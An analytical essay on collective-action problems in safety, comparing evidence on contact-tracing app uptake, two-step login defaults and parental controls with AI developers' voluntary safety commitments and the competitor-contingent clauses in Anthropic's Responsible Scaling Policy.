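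A developer's promise to test if its rivals do doesn't show whether it is in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer in a dilemma also gains when its rivals test and so has good reason to make the same promise. Its behaviour once its rivals were verifiably testing would be better evidence. It would keep testing in an assurance game but look for a way to stop in a dilemma.

The answer probably differs between safeguards and between developers. The table shows an assurance game because one release can cause the disaster and a second can't make it worse. If each release does separate damage, as with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, a developer's best choice doesn't depend on its rival's. It gains from testing only if the damage from its own release would lower its payoff by more than 3. Ordinary harms that fall mainly on outsiders are therefore more likely to create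 a dilemma.

Developers may disagree about how much a catastrophe would harm them. Suppose one puts its loss at 2 and the other puts its own at 6. The first will release whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, will release too. Convincing evidence of the danger could change this outcome without any penalty if it raised the first developer's estimate above 3.

Even in an assurance game, a developer needs to be very confident that its rivals will test. With a loss of 6, testing is the better choice only if the developer thinks its only rival is more than 50% likely to test. With nine independent rivals, each would have to be about 93% likely to test. A minimum participation rule reduces the risk of going first, since nobody's promise is binding until enough others have joined. The rule doesn't stop a developer in a dilemma from staying out, or from breaking its promise later.

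In both games, a penalty above 3 for releasing without tests makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does, whether each developer would lose 2 or 6 in a disaster. When each would lose 2, a penalty between 1 and 3 turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which the developers still have to trust each other.

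## What raised uptake among the public

Researchers most carefully tested advertisements, emails and small payments, whose effects in randomized trials were mostly modest or short-lived. Uptake rose more when Apple and Google built tracing into phones, and when Singapore prepared to require its app for entry to shopping malls. But those changes reached a whole state or country at once, so it is hard to tell how much of each increase they caused.

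The table lists the tools roughly in order of how good the evidence is.

| Tool | Best evidence | Effect on uptake | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Two randomized trials in Germany that checked installation | Two to three times as many active users after two weeks in one trial, no clear difference after eight months | €10 per person paid in that trial |
| Messages | One randomized trial that checked installation, others that counted clicks | Very little on installation, up to twice as many clicks | Almost nothing per email |
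| Tracing built into the phone, with prompts | Comparisons between US states | Over 25% of adults within weeks in Maryland, against 13% in about four months in Virginia | Under $1 per user in most states |
| Conditions of access | One country, before and after | From about half the population to almost 90% in four months | Free devices, and less freedom to refuse |
| Bundled benefits | Timing of downloads, surveys about imaginary apps | Unknown | Extra features to build and run |
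| Starting in tight communities | Pilots with no comparison group | Unknown | Local marketing |

### Messages

The best test of messages was in Germany. Munzert and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking and promoting the usage of a COVID-19 contact tracing app*, combined a survey with tracking data from participants' phones, so they could see who installed the national app, the Corona-Warn-App. Videos that explained the app and encouraged people to use it had very little effect, while small payments in a second experiment raised uptake strongly.

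Dooley, Turjeman and colleagues (2022), in *Field Evidence of the Effects of Privacy, Data Transparency, and Pro-social Appeals*, thought the videos might not have been a fair test, because people watched them during a survey and each video mixed several messages. They instead ran 14 versions of a Google advertisement for Louisiana's app. The advertisements appeared about 7 million times in February 2021. People clicked on 0.46% of those that promised to "Reduce COVID infections" and 0.34% of those that offered to notify them of exposure. The first message drew about a third more clicks per appearance, but this was only one extra click for every 850 or so appearances.

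Reassuring people about privacy raised the odds that they clicked on an advertisement by 11 to 20% when it appealed to the common good. But telling them that app data stays on the device cut the odds by 38% when the advertisement appealed to their own interest.

Emails produced a bigger difference in Pennsylvania. In *Effect of Nudges on Downloads of COVID-19 Exposure Notification Apps*, Sharif, Dixon and colleagues (2021) sent one of four emails to each of 39,937 members of a health insurer. Each email described the benefit either to the reader or to friends, family and the wider community. Half also mentioned that over 650,000 Pennsylvanians had already downloaded the app. The table shows how many of those who opened each email clicked the download link.

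| | Without the number of downloads | With the number of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to others | 17.7% | 8.4% |
| Benefit to the reader | 9.0% | 8.3% |

(The article's text gives different rates for three of the four emails, but these are the ones that match its counts of clicks.)

Sharif and colleagues suggest that readers who hear how many others have joined may feel less needed, a form of free riding. The figure of 650,000 may instead have sounded low, since it was only about 5% of the state's population. But a low number should also have put off readers of the email about their own benefit, because the app protects its user only if other people have it. Including the number hardly changed clicks on that email, so the first explanation fits better.

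A third experiment used the daily newsletter of a Covid-19 website with 152,556 subscribers. According to *Don't get it or don't spread it*, 6.3% of readers clicked on a link to tracing apps when the newsletter described the benefit to themselves, 6.6% when it described the benefit to others and 7.3% when it described both. The website assigned subscribers to versions by surname and sent each version on a different day, so the small differences could have other causes.

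Bonardi and colleagues had advised campaigns to mention the user's own benefit instead of presenting the app as a sacrifice. The American trials give weak support for mentioning other people, though the same article describes a Facebook experiment in which "protect your community" drew fewer clicks than "protect yourself". None of these experiments measured installations. Improving messages costs little and is worth doing, but there is no good evidence that better wording alone would have raised a country's uptake from 20% to 30%.

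### Payments

*Data Donations for Digital Contact Tracing* describes a second German trial, with students at the University of Passau in the summer of 2020. The main analysis covers 173 students who did not yet have the Corona-Warn-App and whose phones could run it. The researchers checked by webcam or screenshot that students had installed the app and turned on contact tracing, then checked again after two weeks and eight months.

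| Offer | Active after 14 days | Active after eight months |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 19% | 17% |
| €10 at once for installing | about 40% | about 20% |
| €10 after two weeks of use | 58% | 29% |

Immediate payment persuaded the most students to install the app, but more than half of that group had stopped using it within two weeks. A fourth group could keep the €10 or give it to charity, and its uptake was no higher than among students who received the money without that choice. The researchers found no sign that payment put off people who wanted to help for its own sake.

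After eight months, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. Students who had installed the app for money were more likely to have stopped using it than those who had installed it without payment. They had noticed drawbacks such as battery drain and seen little benefit, and using an app that runs silently in the background doesn't become a habit. The researchers concluded that one-off payments don't work in the long term and suggested repeated ones. But the trial was too small to settle this. With groups of 38 and 52 students, the gap between 29% and 17% could easily be due to chance, but a lasting effect of that size would be useful.

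Paying students after two weeks cost about €15 per extra active user, including payments to students who would have used the app anyway. Paying them immediately cost €40 or more. A government would probably also have to pay people who already had the app, to avoid rewarding others for having waited. In the Passau sample, 46% already had it, and paying them too would raise the cost of the delayed payment scheme to about €40 per extra user.

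A cost of €40 per additional user could still be good value. In England and Wales, modelling estimated that 16.5 million users averted 284,000 cases in three months, or one case for every 58 users. Because the benefit grows with the square of uptake, each additional user averts about twice as many cases as the average user, so 29 additional users would avert one case, at a cost of about €1,200. The cost would be higher if paid users dropped out sooner than others, as they did in Passau.

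The trial also measured how much surveys overstate uptake. The researchers asked another 94 students whether they would install the app, without requiring them to do it. The share who said they would was 2.3 times the share who had installed it when the researchers checked.

### Tracing built into the phone

At first, Americans who wanted a tracing app had to find it in an app store and install it. In September 2020, Apple and Google launched Exposure Notifications Express, which let a state offer tracing without building its own app. iPhone users only had to turn on a setting, while Android users installed a simple ready-made app. Phones in participating states also displayed a prompt inviting their owners to join. The figures that Time magazine collected that December show how much faster people signed up:

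| State | System | Share of adults signed up | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Own app | 4.6% | Over three months |
| North Carolina and Pennsylvania | Own apps | About 6% each | Just over two months |
| Virginia | Own app | 13% | About four months |
| Washington | Express | Nearly 17% | Four days |
| Connecticut | Express | Over 20% | Less than a week |
| Maryland | Express | Over 25% | About two weeks |
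| Colorado | Express | Over 28% | About a month |

The Express states launched during a winter surge, when more people were worried about the virus. But the surge also reached Alabama, where sign-ups rose only from 3% to 4.6% between late October and early December. Nevada's own app, published in August, had reached 5% of adults when the state added Express, and four days later the figure was above 9%.

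Either the prompts or the easier installation could explain the faster sign-ups. California's figures suggest that installation mattered. Aronoff-Spencer, Nebeker and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Key Performance Indicators for the California COVID-19 Exposure Notification System*, estimate that people activated the system on 10 million iPhones and 0.9 million Android phones. Even if Californians owned three iPhones for every Android phone, an iPhone would have been more than three times as likely to have the system on. The prompts mattered too, since activations peaked in the first week, when Apple was sending alerts.

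Express was also cheap. A Colorado official told Time that the state could spend on publicity the money it would otherwise have paid a developer. In 2021, Linux Foundation Public Health put the total cost at under $1 per user in most states, much of it for marketing.

But many of the people who joined so easily did not warn their contacts when they tested positive. By July 2021, about 29% of Californians had activated the system, close to the NHS app's 28%. The state texted a link to everyone with a positive laboratory test, whether or not they used the system. If users were as likely to catch the virus as anyone else, about 480,000 of these people were users. Only 68,107 warned their contacts, a reporting rate of about 14%, compared with 72% in the NHS app's first three months. In California, about 1.2% of encounters were between two users, with the infected one reporting the positive test,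 compared with 5.6% in England and Wales. Similar uptake therefore gave about a fifth of the protection.

Other states had the same problem. AppleInsider cites a Business Insider investigation of 17 states, where about 25% of residents had installed a tracing app but users had logged only 2.1% of cases. On the same assumption, about 9% of infected users reported their infection. The share was higher in Maryland, at about 24%, where 40% of residents had installed an app and users had logged 9.7% of cases.

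One explanation is that prompts bring in people who don't care much about the app, as the payments in Passau did. Another is that reporting was awkward in California, where the link expired after 24 hours and users who opened it still had to approve the warnings. People opened 446,634 links, but only 15% led to a warning. The NHS app loaded many results automatically and only needed the user's consent. The Californian data can't distinguish between the two explanations, but an awkward reporting process is much easier to fix than a lack of interest.

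Masel and colleagues argue that Apple and Google should have switched on the exchange of Bluetooth codes by default and let owners turn it off, as Apple already did with its service for finding lost devices. Users would still have had to consent before the system warned their contacts. Masel and colleagues think the companies held back because a privacy scandal could have damaged their brands, while a more effective system would have earned them little extra credit. Nobody tried this default, but it could have raised uptake far above what prompts achieved.

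### Bundled benefits

An app that does something useful every week gives people a reason to install it that doesn't depend on how many others have it. In the assurance game, this lowers the tipping point. If the benefit Alice gets from an extra feature offsets the app's drawbacks for her, she will install the app even if she expects nobody else to.

The NHS app let people check in to a pub or restaurant by scanning a poster instead of writing down their details, see the risk level in their area, and order tests. Masel and colleagues credit such features with the relatively high uptake of the British and German apps. The check-in feature was especially well targeted because it attracted people who spent time indoors with strangers. In Germany, installations rose again when the app began to store the European Union's Covid certificates.

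This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most people who ever installed the NHS app did so within about four weeks of its launch, when posters, publicity and the second wave of infections coincided, making their effects hard to separate. Other evidence comes from surveys in which people choose between hypothetical apps. *Learning From the Past to Improve the Future* describes two such studies, in Germany and the UK, that looked for designs that would lift adoption above 60% and found that extras such as priority testing helped. The Passau result is a reason to heavily discount the adoption rates estimated from these surveys, although the ranking of features may still be right.

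Extra features also attract people who want only those features. At times in the NHS app's first year, up to 29% of its users had contact tracing switched off but could still use the app to get into a pub.

### Singapore's TraceTogether

Singapore had higher uptake than any of these places. Its app, TraceTogether, used Bluetooth like the others, but it let health workers identify an infected user's contacts. A separate system, SafeEntry, required people to check in at shops, offices and other venues, and recorded their visits. From September 2020, people could also collect a free TraceTogether token, a small device that did the app's job without a phone.

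| Date | Share with the app or a token | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | About a sixth | The app was voluntary |
| 29 October 2020 | About half | The government had made 70% a condition of reopening |
| 11 December 2020 | Over 60% | Some venues, such as cinemas, were trying out TraceTogether-only entry |
| 21 December 2020 | Over 70% | The target was met |
| 26 February 2021 | Almost 90% of eligible residents | The public knew that police had used the data |
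| 17 May 2021 | Already over 90% | TraceTogether became the only way to check in |

Uptake in Singapore passed 90% before the nationwide rule requiring the TraceTogether app or token for entry took effect, although people often cite the country as proof that such a rule works. MDDI, the country's digital ministry, gave the 90% figure when it announced that the rule would start on 1 June, a date it later brought forward to 17 May. Masel and colleagues describe the rule as coming both before and after the rise in uptake in the same article. The rule may still have caused much of the rise, because people had known since the autumn that it was coming. Mothership's *TraceTogether token & app must be used by 70% of S'pore population* (2020) quotes a minister's plan to extend the requirement from cinemas to restaurants and shopping malls.

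The free tokens probably mattered too. *TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, from Singapore's Ministry of Health, reports almost 3 million users in late October, including 562,000 people with tokens. By 21 December, there were about 3.8 million users, and 1.75 million tokens had gone out (Yeo, 2020, *TraceTogether hits 70% usage target among S'pore residents before Christmas*). The number of tokens rose by more than the number of users, so some people must have switched from the app. MDDI's *TraceTogether Adoption Surpasses 70%* acknowledges that demand for tokens was far higher than the government had expected.

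The 70% target offered everyone looser restrictions if enough people joined. A selfish person would have left this to others, since one more user hardly affects whether a country reaches 70%. But by setting the target, the government also showed people that it expected most of their neighbours to join, which matters in an assurance game because each person is willing to join if enough others do. Malay Mail (2020) reports that officials saw an obstacle in the common belief that checking in with SafeEntry was enough. The token, the target and the coming rule overlapped, so nobody can say what each contributed.

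In January 2021, Singapore's government admitted that police had used TraceTogether data in a criminal investigation in May 2020. The police found nothing useful because the suspect didn't have the app. The app's developers and politicians had promised to use the data only for contact tracing, although Singapore's criminal law already allowed police access. ETHOS's *Contact Tracing Tech Across the Data Life Cycle* (2021), an article in a Singaporean civil service journal, describes people deleting the app or leaving their tokens at home. They objected less to the loss of privacy than to the broken promise. Parliament then passed a law restricting police use of the data to investigations of serious crimes.

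The official count kept rising despite the backlash. The Nation Thailand's *Contact tracing process shortened with almost 90% of Singapore residents using TraceTogether* (2021) gives a figure of 4.7 million people in late February. But this figure included everyone who had downloaded the app or collected a token, even if they left the token at home. The scandal may have reduced the number of people carrying a working device without affecting the count. A rule on entry partly solves this problem, since people must have the device with them to get in.

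Few governments went as far as Singapore's. *Digital exposure notification tools* classes 150 of the 224 Covid apps it covers worldwide as voluntary and 15 as compulsory, with the rest unclear. Singaporeans also had unusually high trust in their government, which Masel and colleagues consider critical to the country's high uptake. The same rule could provoke more refusal in a country with less trust.

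### Starting in one community

In 2020, Farronato and colleagues argued in the Harvard Business Review that contact-tracing apps should launch in close-knit communities before going national. The effect of clustering supports this approach, since the first users get some protection from one another and so have a reason to recommend the app.

California came closest to testing whether uptake spreads outwards from a campus. It piloted its system at two University of California campuses from September 2020, which helped the developers improve the wording and design. But the statewide launch in December reached everybody at once through Apple's alerts, so it didn't test whether uptake would spread from the campuses.

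Small communities elsewhere reached high uptake after intensive publicity, such as the students in Leuven and the town in the La Gomera trial. In *Use of Digital COVID-19 Exposure Notifications at a Large Gathering*, 74% of respondents at a public health conference in Washington State had the state's system active. People at such a conference are among the easiest to persuade to use an app, and those who answered the survey may have been even more willing. None of these cases included a comparison with a similar community that had no local campaign. Nobody appears to have run a proper test, which would launch the app early at randomly chosen campuses and compare uptake in the surrounding towns with uptake in towns around other campuses.

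### Two-step login and parental controls

Many online safety settings also protect only the people who switch them on. Two-step login, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password, is a good test of defaults because few people used it even though it had been available for years. A Google engineer told a security conference in January 2018 that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it. Twitter reported a rate of 2.6% for the second half of 2021.

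Google then began turning on two-step login by default during 2021 for accounts that already had a suitable backup, such as a phone number. In February 2022 it announced that it had enrolled more than 150 million people this way and that break-ins to their accounts had fallen by half. The comparison is Google's own and had no randomized control group, but it measures harm as well as enrollment, which most evaluations of tracing apps cannot do.

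Turning a measure on by default suits two-step login better than tracing. Once the setting is on, the account's owner has to complete the second step to get in, so protection doesn't depend on the owner choosing to comply each time. The setting also protects each person whatever other people do. A tracing system that was on by default would still have needed infected users to report their infection and exposed users to stay at home when warned.

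Parental controls on social media show how little a setting achieves when two people have to act. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022. Of the parents who supervised an account, fewer than 10% had changed any of its settings. Together, these figures imply that fewer than 1% of teenagers had a parent who had changed a setting. Snapchat's chief executive told the US Senate the same month that about 200,000 parents used its controls. The app then had around 20 million teenage users in the United States.

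Instagram moved teenagers into restricted accounts automatically. In April 2025, its owner, Meta, reported that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions. Inertia only partly explains this, because users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions. The figure also leaves out children who gave a false age when they signed up, and they may most want to avoid the restrictions.

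AI chatbots have started from the same position as social media. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. They take effect only if both parent and teenager agree, because one has to send an invitation and the other has to accept it. The teenager can later break the link, although the parent is then told.

OpenAI also announced that month that it was building a system to estimate users' ages and apply protections for teenagers automatically. Because the system doesn't require parents to act, it could reach the families least likely to set up controls. Its coverage would depend on how often it misclassifies teenagers as adults, and on whether teenagers who dislike the restrictions can find another chatbot without them.

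## AI developers' safety promises when rivals do not match them

Sixteen companies have signed the voluntary AI safety commitments that the White House announced in 2023. Signing is only a first step, like downloading a tracing app. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their commitments and found it, on average, for 53% of the actions they checked.

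### What the companies did after signing

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies agreed to have people attack their models to find flaws, share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect their model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. There was no penalty for breaking a commitment, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

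Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. The commitment on model weights became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own published documents, gathered up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

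OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%). Apple, which had signed five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 4 points (13%). The top six companies all scored at least 60%, and were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned all the points, about 8 out of a possible 48.

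These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company that guards its weights closely but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unguarded. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a detailed description of a security system can help a thief. Some companies that scored zero largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The true rate of compliance on weights is therefore probably above 17%, but the public evidence is not enough to tell how far above.

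The scores can also overstate the effect of the promises, because a company might have earned a point for something it would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months on what they have done about each commitment, partly to show whether signing changed anything. The July 2023 version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than those then on the market, such as GPT-4, so on a literal reading a company that never built one had committed to very little.

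An average across companies is a poor guide to safety, because a thief who wants an advanced model needs only one company with such a model to be careless.

### A promise to pause, with an exception for rivals

Many of the White House commitments covered things that a careful company might do anyway. A promise about future models can be much harder to keep, since it may require a company to stop work while rivals continue. In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework with such a promise, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

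Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used if-then rules. If a model became able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were still far from the threshold for requiring those safeguards or if the safeguards were in place. If it could not put them in place at once, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, which implied a pause whenever the protection wasn't ready.

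Williams and Freund trace an exception that was in Anthropic's policy from the start. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then also urge the US government to regulate.

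Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case it could make to governments and other companies. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the strongest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic's example was the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. This level is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND considers it "currently not possible".

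These reasons rest on an argument about collective action that Anthropic makes in the policy. If one developer paused to build safeguards and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

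Anthropic divided its safeguards into two lists. It promises to keep the first whatever its rivals do. That list includes the protections against chemical and biological weapons that it switched on in May 2025, such as software that blocks dangerous questions and answers. The second list contains recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to resist theft by most governments. Anthropic does not promise to follow these if its rivals do not.

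### Three commitments that depend on competitors

Some of the second list becomes binding if competitors behave in certain ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has been in force since 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Its Appendix A contains three competitor-contingent commitments:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
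|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it has caught up |
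| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Neither promise to delay applies when several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. Under the appendix, one careless competitor is enough to stop the second promise from applying, however careful the others are, provided that it has a highly capable model or soon will.

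If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose much the same risk, it must also publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board, must both approve the decision. These duties make a decision to go ahead more visible and harder to make, but they don't prevent it.

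The first two commitments apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic's models meet this standard if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and the doubling plausibly comes largely from AI doing the research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year's progress is worth a 9-fold increase in computing power, a doubled year's is worth an 81-fold increase.

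Anthropic may now have reached that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing to investors of 10 November 2026 in which the company determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

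Whether either promise to delay takes effect then depends on evidence about competitors, which is hard to get. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, had unusually deep access to Anthropic's data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That reason is understandable, but the redactions also hide the evidence from any competitor that wants to match Anthropic's safeguards. If every company does the same, none can get the strong evidence about the others that a commitment like Anthropic's second one requires.

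### Three firms, one of which stays out

Williams and Freund observe that under its old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and would lower them only if competitors did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

A simplified example with three firms, A, B and C, shows the difference between the two policies. Each firm's safeguards are either strong or basic. Under the old rule, A starts with strong safeguards and may drop to basic ones if a capable rival has only those. Under the new rule, A starts with basic safeguards and moves to strong ones if every capable rival has them or if no rival is close.

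| What A knows about the others | A's safeguards under the old rule | A's safeguards under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| B and C both have strong safeguards | Strong | Strong |
| B has strong safeguards, C has basic ones | Strong, but A may drop to basic | Basic |
| B has strong safeguards, A can't tell what C has | Strong | Basic |
| B and C are far from building such a model | Strong | Strong while the lead lasts |

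When C openly stays out, both rules allow the same result, but under the old rule A has to decide to lower its safeguards and defend that decision, while under the new one it can leave them as they are. (Anthropic would still have to try to match any significantly better safeguard of B's that it could adopt for about what B paid, or less.) When C's safeguards are unknown, A's stay strong under the old rule and basic under the new one. This may be the most common case, given how much AI companies redact.

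The starting point matters even if every firm is willing to have strong safeguards. If all three firms follow the old rule, they begin with strong safeguards and have no grounds to drop them. If they all follow the new rule, they begin with basic safeguards. None is obliged to strengthen them, and each waits for evidence that the other two have done so. These are the two stable outcomes of an assurance game, and the rule determines which one the firms start in.

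One advantage of the new rule is that a careless C doesn't count as a competitor if it is far behind. If B has strong safeguards, A must then match them and delay its own models until it does. A firm that stays out releases the others from their promises only if it is capable enough to compete with them.

### Clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Three other leading developers also allowed for rivals' behaviour in the frameworks they published in 2025, though developers revise these documents often and later versions may differ. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 resembles Anthropic's old rule in that OpenAI may lower its safeguards for a type of risk if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.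 It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. In the three-firm example, A could lower its safeguards only to just above C's level.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 took a similar approach a year before Anthropic did. DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that they would protect society only if all relevant developers had similar ones. Whether DeepMind adopted them itself might depend on whether others did. This is looser than OpenAI's clause, because DeepMind did not promise to stay more careful than the least careful developer.

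Rivals can indirectly affect the strictest rule in Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Under this rule, Meta would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. If a rival has already released a model that makes the same attack possible, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it. On a literal reading, the promise then no longer applies, without Meta having to lower a safeguard or announce anything.

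The four companies' clauses have different triggers and preconditions, but each gives a careless rival some influence over how careful the others have to be. If all the other developers rely on such clauses, one firm's release can weaken several frameworks at once. The chance that all the frameworks hold is then lower than it would be if no firm's promise depended on what its rivals do.

### Lost trust and the effect on other companies

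Many people had believed Anthropic's promise to pause. The commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many had relied on when making important decisions. According to an earlier post under the same title, some outsiders concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. That post also raised the question of why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

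Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should have corrected that impression.

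The timing supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold in the old policy, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in writing, in detail, how it had reduced the risks from models with goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold with a higher one and removed the requirement. Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the same risks voluntarily, so the public lost little information. But other developers learned that Anthropic could change a promise just as it was about to take effect, which makes it harder for them to rely on the next one.

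Other companies might also follow Anthropic in weakening their safety promises. Anthropic's influence on their decisions to make such promises is fairly clear, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and some companies later built similar defences against biological weapons. Williams and Freund fear that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now weaken their own promises, especially on pausing, without adding the new reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange.

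*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the upward influence works through hiring. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, Amodei, its chief executive, asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This gives a developer a reason to adopt a safeguard whatever its rivals do, just as a useful extra feature gave people a reason to install a tracing app. It presumably works best for practices that recruits can see and that burden a company far less than losing recruits would, so it is less likely to bring about a long pause.

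Mowshowitz raises two doubts about the method in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The first is a suspicion that some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The larger objection is that a leading company pushes its rivals to race faster as well as to adopt better habits. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

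### Is honesty about limits a good enough reply?

Williams and Freund at first opposed the change but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options when it could not meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception for rivals, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else. They prefer the third, partly because they had never expected a pause.

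That argument is weaker if Anthropic can slow down alone, and it has since done so. Amodei said in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months, according to Constantin (2026) in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the company's steps voluntary and unilateral.

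Anthropic's share filing a month earlier gave little reason to expect the pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as ruling out slowing down alone, except by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped on news of the pause. This counts against the idea that any delay is ruinous, though a one-day rise can't show that a long delay would be cheap.

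These delays lasted weeks or months, and Anthropic could end them at any time. Since April 2026, the policy has explicitly stated that the company is free to pause even when no commitment requires it. This freedom can protect the public, but it does little to reassure rivals, who need to know in advance that Anthropic will continue to hold back. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable, and wants legislation to set its pace.

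### Who checks the reports

Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with a list of safety goals and a Risk Report published every three to six months. Williams and Freund value both, especially because the reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* show that it met one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined, and Anthropic made that comparison itself.

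METR, an outside organisation, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic had reported that progress was speeding up by a factor of less than 2, and Zinner notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the private version, read the same assessment and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that they had crossed it.

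Two of the three competitor-contingent commitments depend on this threshold, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 could determine whether Anthropic is committed to a delay. No method for measuring AI progress is nearly that precise. Anthropic also defines the threshold that triggers its own commitments, and it revised the definition in April and again in July 2026. The July revision made clear that the threshold isn't met if AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, leaving progress steady. This is sensible because the threshold is meant to catch progress that keeps accelerating.

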